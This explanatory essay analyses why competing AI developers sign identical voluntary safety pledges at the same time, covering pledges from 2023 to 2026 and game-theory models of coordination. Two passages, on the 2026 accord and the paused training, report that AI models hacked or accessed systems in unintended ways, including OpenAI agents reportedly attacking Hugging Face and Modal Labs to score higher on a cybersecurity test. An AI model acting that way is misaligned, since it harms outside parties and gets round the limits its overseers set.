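# Why competing AI firms sign identical voluntary commitments at the same time

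## The joint pledges of 2023 to 2026

A joint pledge is a voluntary text that several competing companies adopt together. AI developers have adopted several since July 2023, when seven American companies made the same eight promises to the White House on the same day. Most of the promises concern safety, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have repeatedly signed the same text on the same date, which is odd for rivals. They compete for the same researchers, customers and investors, and one can get ahead while another spends time on testing. One would expect such rivals to promise different things at different times, or to promise nothing. Each time they signed together, there was a convener, meaning a government, official or body that invites the companies, manages the text and sets the date.

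A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A safety framework is a published policy in which a company states which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

| Text | Date | Convener | Companies | Chief promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | 21 July 2023, with later rounds in September 2023 and July 2024 | Biden administration | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability; then Apple | Eight practices, among them testing, security and labels for AI-generated content | None |
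| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (US); Cohere (Canada); Mistral AI (France); Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea); G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (UAE); Zhipu.ai (China); four more by February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; halt if risks stay above them | The French summit of February 2025 |
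| EU code | Published 10 July 2025, open for signature since | European Commission | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | Document models, respect copyright, manage systemic risks | The AI Act's own dates |
| 2026 White House accord | 29 September 2026 | President Trump | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor, a board committee | None at signing |
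| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation | No signatories; participants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten general principles | None |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every row.

### What the companies promised

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find flaws), share information, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also agreed to reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments are to research societal risks and to use AI to help address the world's greatest challenges.

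All eight reappeared in May 2024, in the same order, as "current best practices" in the opening of the Seoul commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full wording in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Some of the wording is so loose that a company can "work toward information sharing" for years without sharing anything.

The Seoul summit added more demanding commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, setting out the thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable". The framework must also describe how the company will keep risks under those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. Unlike the 2023 list, the Seoul commitments include a conditional promise to stop, in which the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring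 the risk down.

The wording around the promise gives companies considerable discretion, though. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, once in the passage on consulting home governments about thresholds. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why. The text covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a standard that rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2024 no longer meets it. A company some way behind the leaders could sign in good faith and have no model to which the promises apply.

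Independent experts prepared the EU code as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security matters only to the few providers whose models fall under the Act's rules on "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing brings less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. None of the other texts offers its signatories such a legal benefit.

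Press reports in August 2025 counted 26 signatories to the code, while the Commission's current list has 21 names and, separately, xAI. The Commission updates the list as it confirms signatures, so any count is accurate only for its date, and some names have evidently left. The large developers on the list are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. The other fourteen signatories are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

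The 2026 White House accord is the shortest of the signed texts, a page or so plus signatures. It goes by two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, used "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's new term for AI. Under either name it has four layers:

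- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes what is wrong.

The accord is unusually concrete in one phrase, which commits companies to making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". As Mascellino noted, three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models did roughly that. Other parts of the accord are looser. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes wording under which the internal team must ensure that controls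 are "operating as intended", but each company decides what is intended. The signatories left common standards to later meetings.

Sources give the accord's sixth signatory three different names, all of which refer to the same developer. Reports in September named xAI, for which Elon Musk signed, while The News International wrote of the "social media platform X". By December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which covered the deadlines the companies had since accepted, listed SpaceX. No company had joined or dropped out. xAI had absorbed X before SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026.

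The Dumfries House Principles are the vaguest of the five texts. Their headings include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", and probably no company would object to either. The headings come with more detailed "practical implications". One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health or justice.

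It is doubtful that any company has pledged itself to these principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) refers to "signatories" and to companies that put their names to the text. But the Ditchley Foundation, which convened the work, refers in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) to participants who "contributed to the development of the Principles". In D'Cruz's *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), the King's Foundation thanked those who attended and contributed. OpenAI's George Osborne said that his company welcomed the principles, which is weaker than adopting them. By the Ditchley Foundation's account, the companies helped write a text that the foundation then published. It is best to treat the principles as a borderline case, useful for comparison because so many of the same companies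 took part, and to count only the other four as joint pledges.

### How voluntary, how identical, how simultaneous

A pledge is voluntary if no law requires a company to sign it, but the pressure to sign can still vary widely. The Dumfries House Principles are at the mild end, with no penalties and no body to check on anyone. A company that refused to sign the 2023 or Seoul text would have broken no rule, but it would have publicly refused a government. Much the same is true of the 2026 accord. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it, but Trump, the president of the country where all six signatories have their headquarters, called it "morally binding".

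The EU code is voluntary in a narrower sense, because a company that declines to sign it must still comply with the AI Act and can choose only how to prove that it does. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the Commission responded that xAI must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

In August 2026 the Trump administration completed a scheme for testing frontier models before their release. Participation is optional, but in June the government had applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, and forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, concluded that the scheme amounts to licensing and is "voluntary" in name only. Even if that conclusion goes too far, a company that has seen the government force a competitor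 to withdraw its models does not have a free choice in the ordinary sense.

The Seoul commitments bind every company to the same words but not to the same obligations. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company decides for itself which risks count as intolerable. Every company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds a threshold, but each sets its own threshold. If a company sets its threshold so high that no model it plans to build will reach it, the promise doesn't restrict its plans, even though it has signed the same sentence as a rival with a strict threshold. Obligations also differ between firms under the 2026 accord, because each firm's auditor examines that firm's own controls.

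Even the wording can differ between signatories of the EU code, since a company can accept one chapter and leave the others. Outsiders cannot make the comparison for the August 2026 testing scheme. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the text, and only a select group of companies knows the details. The table therefore omits the scheme.

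The pledges differ most in how close together the companies signed. The 2026 accord is the clearest case of simultaneous signing, since six executives and a president signed it on one day. Sixteen companies joined the Seoul commitments on the opening day of a summit held mostly online. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, days before the French summit at which the safety frameworks were due.

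Companies joined the 2023 White House commitments over the course of a year. Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, dates the first seven companies' commitments to 21 July 2023. Eight more followed that September, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The EU code has no common signing date. A company can sign at any time by emailing a completed form to the Commission.

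So companies sign together when a convener holds an event and announces the names there, and they sign at different times when the list stays open. This suggests that they sign at the same time partly because someone else chose the time, though it does not explain why they accept the invitation.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is coordination between rivals. Each company would take costly precautions if it could trust the others to do the same, and signing a common text on the same date gives it some of that trust. A second explanation is cheap talk. Signing requires no sacrifice and binds nobody, while refusing looks bad, so careful and careless companies both sign. A third is regulatory anticipation, in which companies accept a voluntary text now to avoid, delay or shape a binding rule they expect later.

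| Explanation | Wording | Timing | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Precise enough for rivals to notice a breach, above all where precautions are expensive | All at once, because nobody wants to go first; the absence of a close rival deters the rest | New precautions at many firms at about the same time; if one firm retreats, others follow |
| Cheap talk | Vague, or a description of what the firms already do | Whenever a convener offers a public occasion | No change at the date of signing; careful firms stay careful and careless ones careless |
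| Regulatory anticipation | Close to the rule under discussion, without the parts that firms most dislike | When a binding rule looks likely, and with a convener who can influence it | Visible compliance while the threat lasts, and less once it fades |

Every explanation in the table is consistent with a signing ceremony, so the most striking fact about these pledges does little to show which explanation is right. The wording of the pledges helps somewhat more. For instance, the Seoul promise to halt goes further than cheap talk would need to, but coordination would seem to require more than thresholds that each company sets for itself.

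Later conduct is the best test, but only what a company did because of the pledge counts, since it might have done some of what it promised anyway. More than one explanation can also be true, because companies may sign the same accord for different reasons, and the signatures alone do not show which. Anthropic might sign to draw its rivals along, another company to please the president, and a third in the hope that Congress will then leave the matter alone.

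## Who writes the text, who signs and who refuses

Competing AI firms sign identical pledges at the same time partly because one convener manages the draft and sets the date. A company invited to the White House on Friday can sign the text it is offered or decline, but it cannot sign a different text or choose another day.

What the matching wording shows about the companies depends on who wrote the draft. If officials wrote it and the companies only signed it, the wording is no evidence about the companies. If one company wrote it, its rivals signed a competitor's text, which needs more explanation. Both have happened since 2023.

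### How each text came about

The 2023 White House commitments grew out of a meeting on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris received the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Eleven weeks later, after negotiations with officials, seven companies had agreed to eight promises. Outsiders know little about who proposed which sentence, but the limited scope of several promises looks like the product of bargaining. These promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models then on the market, so no signatory had to test a product it was already selling. The companies that joined later accepted the existing text.

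Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did. The Seoul commitments turned that request into a promise with a deadline. They also reused promises from the White House commitments, which nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already accepted in Washington. Each pledge is identical for everyone who signs it, and the pledges also resemble one another, partly because conveners reuse old wording, which saves them a negotiation.

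The EU code took far longer to write. The European Commission asked independent experts to draft it, and they began in September 2024 with almost a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and finished in July 2025, more than two months late. Developers had their own workshops with the experts, but no vote. Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that the finished code needed approval from the EU's member states and the Commission's AI Office. No company had to approve it. Large technology firms and the heads of some European companies criticised the process and asked for more time to comply.

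A competitor drafted the 2026 White House accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, where Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who was sitting next to him. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on several news reports, Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before Trump's lunch for AI executives on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

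Trump and a signatory split the convener's work, with Trump providing the occasion and the date and the signatory managing much of the text. The process took about a week, compared with more than nine months for the EU code.

Two other episodes in Washington that year show how much it matters who writes the text. In May the administration was planning an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models without a licensing regime. Semafor reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order, while OpenAI supported it. One objection, according to Fortune (2026), was that a later administration could easily make a voluntary procedure mandatory. In August, officials wrote a voluntary testing scheme before inviting AI companies to review it. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House to Host AI Companies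 on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were to review "the completed version" of the scheme.

Zuckerberg and Musk helped to stop a government text in May and signed an industry text in September. They may have changed their minds about oversight over the summer, when several companies disclosed alarming incidents, but it is at least as likely that they had objected to government officials writing the text.

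The government has since regained some influence over the details. As Stan reported in December, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed common deadlines with the six signatories. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Like the accord, the deadlines are voluntary and give the same companies the same obligations on the same dates.

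Least is known about how the Dumfries House Principles were drafted. King Charles III brought AI leaders together in September 2026 to consider whether they could jointly champion a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation then ran what it called "further confidential discussions" until December. Confidentiality may have helped rivals speak freely, but it also hides which of them asked for stronger or weaker wording.

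The king cannot regulate or fine anyone, so his case helps show how far an invitation alone can go. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI, who attributed the appeal to Buckingham Palace's cachet and Britain's independence from the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. That appeal was enough to bring people from most of the large American developers to Britain twice in three months and to get their help with a text, but there is no evidence that they signed it.

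### Why a common date attracts companies

Any company can refuse to sign, so a shared draft and signing date do not explain why companies sign. The convener's power does not fully explain it either, since companies have turned down the European Commission, which has considerable power.

Signing on the same day is part of the attraction. Suppose one developer announces on its own that it will not release a model until an outside auditor has approved the company's controls. It has to pay the auditor and may lose weeks on each release. Customers and investors can compare it with rivals that have promised nothing, and those rivals can wait to see how it fares. If all the companies make the same promise together, none has to go first. Each still pays just as much for the auditor, but it no longer stands out as slower than its rivals.

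Signing on the same day ensures only that companies make their promises together. One may hire an auditor the next week while another puts it off, and whether rivals trust each other to follow through is a separate problem. But an executive will find it much easier to defend the decision to a board if everyone else has signed too.

People also notice when a company hasn't signed, and they notice more when more of the others have. If only two companies out of ten sign a pledge, nobody asks about the other eight, but if nine sign, journalists will call the tenth.

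A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let *c* be what signing costs a company, *g* the goodwill it earns from the convener, *n* the number of rivals that sign, and *a* the embarrassment of being absent for each rival that is present. The company signs if

*g* + *a* × *n* ≥ *c*.

Suppose eight identical companies have the invented values *c* = 5, *g* = 2 and *a* = 0.5. If a company expects its seven rivals to sign, it compares 2 + (7 × 0.5) = 5.5 with a cost of 5, and signs. If it expects no rival to sign, it compares 2 with 5, and doesn't. Either all eight sign or none do, and both outcomes are stable. Only the companies' expectations differ between the two cases, since the text and the companies are the same.

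A convener can move companies from one outcome to the other by privately asking each whether it would sign if most of the others did, and holding the ceremony only when enough have said yes. Huang's canvassing before the lunch may have served this purpose. A company only needs to believe that its rivals will sign, and can agree without caring about safety or trusting them to keep their word.

Companies can sign the EU code at any time, but it too had a target date. In its Q&A on signing, the European Commission (2025) asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It would then publish the names of signatories that agreed to be listed. A company still undecided in late July knew that the list would soon appear and that reporters would check it for missing names.

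Press coverage suggests that not signing has a downside, at least for famous companies. Kroet's article is entirely about one company's refusal. The headline on Stan's account of the 2026 accord gave as much space to Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, as to the man who wrote the accord. The absence of lesser-known companies gets almost no attention. According to the Commission's list, seven of the sixteen original Seoul signatories have signed no part of the EU code: Meta, Inflection AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Only Meta's absence became a big story. In the formula, *a* is large for the handful of companies that everyone expects to sign and close to zero for the rest.

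### The most reluctant company

A convener that wants every important company on the list has to offer a text that every one of them will accept. Let *sᵢ* be the strictest text that company *i* would sign. The strictest text that all of them would sign is then

*s* = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *sₙ*),

the limit of the most reluctant company. If the limits of four companies are 3, 6, 7 and 9 on some scale of strictness, the common text can reach 3. The other three would have signed something twice as strict, and a convener that can bear to lose one name can have it.

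The most reluctant company has this influence because it has more to lose by giving way. If it signs a strict text, it has to do more than it wants or break its word. A cautious company that signs a weak text loses little, since it remains free to do more on its own, so it can give way much more easily.

The convener can also raise the limit on what every company will accept, by making its goodwill more valuable or staying out more embarrassing. Or it can choose wording that sounds strict but leaves the difficult quantity unspecified. The White House exempted existing models in 2023. In Seoul, the governments let each company set its own risk thresholds, and the 2026 accord leaves common standards to later meetings. In each case, a hesitant company could sign without knowing of anything specific it would have to give up.

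The 2026 accord is probably the purest example, because a company that had resisted the May order wrote the draft. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had already promised to. The guests disagreed openly about the risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, and Huang questioned him about his warnings during the visit, according to Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*. Both men signed, but afterwards Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". That is hard to explain unless he saw the accord as a minimum. Zuckerberg described it similarly, as "an accord that the whole industry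 could come to".

Still, a very reluctant company would not have volunteered for an outside auditor and a board committee, so by September something had made the companies willing to accept more. Public alarm may be one cause, since the lunch was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and the recent incidents may be another.

No company had a veto over the EU code, so the experts could write a text that went further than the most reluctant developer would accept. By the reasoning above, we would expect some companies not to sign such a text in full. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only part of it.

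### The companies that stayed away

| Company | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU code | 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Absent | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Zhipu | Absent | Signed | Absent | Absent |

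Some gaps in the table have explanations other than refusal. xAI announced itself publicly only nine days before the July 2023 ceremony, so its absence there is unsurprising. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, was unlikely to be invited to a lunch at which an American president celebrated his country's lead over China.

Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is the clearest case. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced it on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code appeared. His main reasons, Kroet reported, were that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared some European businesses' worry that the rules would throttle frontier model development in Europe and hold back companies that wanted to build on those models.

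Meta signed the Washington and Seoul commitments without fuss but refused to sign the EU code. Refusing brought bad publicity and the prospect of more inspections, so Meta presumably expected signing to be worse. This suggests that the code places real demands on the companies that sign it. It is also somewhat to those companies' credit that they accepted terms a close competitor had turned down. Unanimous signing, as in Seoul, doesn't show that a text is empty, because the pressure to sign may simply have been strong.

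The rival reading is that companies refuse because of their legal position or politics, and that what the text asks for has little to do with it. Google's decision to sign the EU code that summer gives this some support, because Google also said publicly that the code and the Act might slow down AI in Europe. That is close to Kaplan's complaint, so the complaint alone cannot explain Meta's refusal.

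Meta's circumstances differed from Google's. Its strategy was to release the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and a developer has less control over a model once other people hold copies. Meta was also on poor terms with the Commission, which had fined it €200 million that April under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. And the Trump administration was attacking European regulation of American technology companies, so defying the Commission carried no risk for a company in Washington and might even help it there. In September 2026 the incentives favored signing, because the president was the convener and the text was Meta's own.

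Signing the EU code creates legal exposure only because the code is tied to a binding law. A company that refuses to sign for fear of that exposure confirms that signing has consequences. A refusal made to please its home government wouldn't be evidence about the text. These motives are hard to separate in Meta's case, though Kaplan's first complaint was about legal uncertainty, and Meta's lawyers had good reason to share that concern.

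xAI's half-signature is easier to interpret. When it signed the safety and security chapter in July 2025, the company said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright part over-reach. A company that wanted to snub Brussels would have refused all three chapters. xAI picked out the provisions it disliked, so its objection was to the content, or to the legal risk attached to that content at a time when authors and publishers were suing AI developers over training data. The experts had written the chapters separately, and this division let the Commission keep a name that it might have lost if signing had been all or nothing. xAI evidently found the copyright promises more expensive than the safety promises. That could mean that it took safety seriously, or that it thought the safety chapter would change little.

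Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch of September 2026, yet Stan reported that neither company signed. Nadella and Bezos probably knew of the text, because Huang was looking for support among the guests and Zuckerberg had circulated the draft, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign.

Several innocent explanations are possible, but none fits well. The organisers may have wanted only companies that build frontier models, and seen Microsoft and Amazon mainly as cloud providers and as investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. But Nvidia signed, and it makes most of its money from chips. Bezos stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and may not have come to speak for Amazon, but Nadella runs Microsoft. The two companies don't generally avoid such exercises, since they had signed all three earlier joint pledges and took part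 in the Dumfries House discussions. Microsoft was also among the companies that reviewed the government's testing framework in August, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’* (2026).

If Microsoft and Amazon did decline the accord, differences in how strict a text each company would tolerate cannot fully explain who signed what. If that were the only difference, Meta's decision to sign the accord and refuse the EU code would mean the code was stricter, but Microsoft's decision to sign the code and decline the accord would mean the opposite. At least one of these decisions would then have to depend on something else, such as who wrote the text, who was asking, or how a particular clause affected a particular company. Microsoft might, for example, dislike a text written by Meta for reasons unrelated to auditors. If nobody asked Microsoft and Amazon to sign, the contradiction disappears, and Meta's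 record is consistent with a company that signs mild texts and refuses a demanding one.

Chinese developers show more plainly how much the convener matters. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the same commitments later. None of the three is on the Commission's list for the EU code, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models Europeans can download and use. Chinese companies were willing to sign similar promises when a Chinese organization invited them. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, adopted a common set of safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with close ties to the Chinese government. That text partly overlaps with the Seoul commitments, for example on red-teaming, data security and transparency.

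Signing varies by region outside China too. Of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, five have their headquarters in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates or China, and none of the five has signed the EU code. Of the eleven from North America and France, eight signed all of it and xAI signed one chapter. Some of the five may have stayed out for business reasons rather than on principle, because they sell too little in Europe to bother with the code. The Seoul summit, which had two host governments and an international guest list, is the only one of these occasions where American, European, Chinese, Korean and Emirati developers all signed the same text.

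## Signing as coordination between rivals

Eight companies can sign a text because being absent would be embarrassing, without any of them changing how it builds models. Coordination in the strict sense requires a firm to take on a burden because it expects its rivals to do the same. Five developers that hire outside auditors in the same month haven't coordinated if each did so because its own customers insisted.

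Telling the difference would require knowing what a firm would do if it learned that its rivals would do nothing. Nobody can run that experiment on Google or OpenAI. But game theory shows when expectations about rivals should change a firm's decision, and what the companies have said and written gives some idea of whether those expectations do change it.

### Two firms

Suppose two developers each have a new model almost ready for release. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to take care (say, by spending two more months on safety tests) or skip it. The table shows what one firm gets, in invented units that cover profit, reputation and anything else its leaders value.

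| | Rival takes care | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm takes care** | 4 | 1 |
| **Firm skips** | 5 in one version, 3 in the other | 2 |

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) used a table of this kind, without numbers, to work out when competing AI companies would develop their systems responsibly. A firm estimates the probability *p* that its rival will take care, and should take care itself if doing so has the higher expected value.

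Start with the version in which a lone skipper gets 5, because it releases two months early and picks up the other firm's customers. The expected values are:

- take care: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- skip: 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*

Skipping is better by exactly 1, whatever *p* is, so both firms skip and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm is tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from the other's restraint without exercising any itself. A promise doesn't change this, because even a firm that is certain its rival will take care gets 5 by skipping and only 4 by taking care.

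Now let the lone skipper get only 3, perhaps because customers and courts punish a firm that cut a corner its rival did not. The value of taking care is still 1 + 3*p*, but skipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Taking care is at least as good when

1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so when *p* ≥ ½.

The game has two stable outcomes, one where both firms take care and one where both skip it, because neither firm gains by switching alone. This makes it an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint if and only if it expects the others to show restraint too. A promise can matter a great deal in this version if it raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6. Whether a firm should believe the promise is a separate question, since even a rival that plans to skip care would want the firm to take it.

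The break-even probability depends on four payoffs. Write *B* for what a firm gets when both take care, *L* for a lone careful firm, *S* for a lone skipper and *N* for when neither takes care. As long as *B* is larger than *S*, and *N* larger than *L*, the firm needs

*p* ≥ (*N* − *L*) / [(*N* − *L*) + (*B* − *S*)].

The difference *N* − *L* is what a firm loses by taking care alone, and *B* − *S* is what it gains by matching a careful rival. Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely, which correspond to the terms of this inequality: more trust (*p*), a better result from joint care (*B*), a smaller loss for a firm that takes care alone (*L*), a smaller gain for a firm that skips alone (*S*), and a worse result when everybody skips (*N*). If executives become more afraid of everybody skipping and lower *N* from 2 to 1.5, the required trust falls from one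 half to one third.

Developers also face the choice again with every new model, which makes mutual care easier to sustain even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm takes care until the other skips, and then skips for good. A firm that skips now gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while a firm that keeps taking care gets 4 each time. If each round counts for a fraction *w* of the one before it, taking care does at least as well as skipping when *w* is at least one third. Companies that expect to compete for years should meet that condition easily. But if they think one or two releases will decide the contest, the threat of later retaliation matters little. Askell and colleagues pointed out that very rapid progress could turn AI development into something closer to a single round.

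It is hard to say whether the lone skipper gets 5 or 3 in the real industry, and the answer may have changed. The figure rises when the prize for being first is large and competitors are close, and falls after accidents. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and another company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach shook Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that the company paused its own model training. If the incident moved executives' estimates from 5 towards 3, it gave promises between rivals a value they had lacked before. That would help explain why calls for a common slowdown came in July and September 2026 and not two years earlier. But the incident also gave each company its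 own reason to be careful, and OpenAI paused without waiting for anyone else.

### Six firms and a minimum number of signers

Six companies signed the 2026 White House accord, so each has five rivals to consider. The assurance game can cover this case with the same payoffs if they depend on whether enough of those rivals take care. If enough do, a firm that takes care gets 4 and one that doesn't gets 3. If too few do, the payoffs are 1 and 2 respectively. By the same calculation as before, a firm should take care if it thinks there is at least an even chance that enough of its rivals will.

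That condition is hard to meet when "enough" means nearly everyone. If all five must take care, and each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all do is *p*⁵, which reaches one half only when *p* is about 0.87.

| Careful rivals needed, out of five | Trust the firm needs in each one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 87% |

So a firm that is 80 percent confident in each of its five rivals should still skip if a single careless developer can spoil the result for everyone. The rivals' decisions probably aren't independent, though, and a joint ceremony could make them less so. If the five always acted together, an even chance would again be enough, and the same would be true for any number of rivals. This is one serious argument for signing on the same day, since it may align companies' expectations of each other more than six separate announcements would.

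A pledge can also be written to take effect only once a minimum number of firms have signed. In the assurance game, this removes the risk that a firm starts spending on care before enough others have agreed to do the same. It could even help in the prisoner's dilemma, if something holds the signers to their word. If a binding pledge needs all six firms, a single refusal voids it, so each firm signs because it gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing. If the pledge needs only four, and four careful firms are enough to give each of them 4, then once four have signed, the other two do better by staying out and collecting 5. Lowering the minimum therefore makes it harder for one stubborn company to block the pledge, but it allows free riding.

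None of the four joint pledges requires a minimum number of signatories. Under the Seoul commitments and the EU code, a company's promises do not depend on how many others have signed.

### The case for coordination and its weak point

The coordination explanation of joint pledges rests on three premises:

1. Firms would accept costly restraint if their rivals accepted it too.
2. They hold back because they aren't sure that the rivals would.
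3. Signing a common text makes them sure enough.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that some firms want shared restraint. In a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, noted how odd it was for a leading company to offer publicly to stop work on its most lucrative products if its competitors stopped too. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), is an older example. In it, OpenAI wrote that if a project with compatible values and enough concern for safety comes close to building human-level general AI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

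Employees have gone further than their employers. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios reported that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman had not committed to anything so drastic, but he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Staff would bear only part of the losses from a slowdown, so their letter is weaker evidence about what companies would accept. Companies still have some reason to listen to these people, because they compete hard to employ them.

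On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic, acting alone, would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

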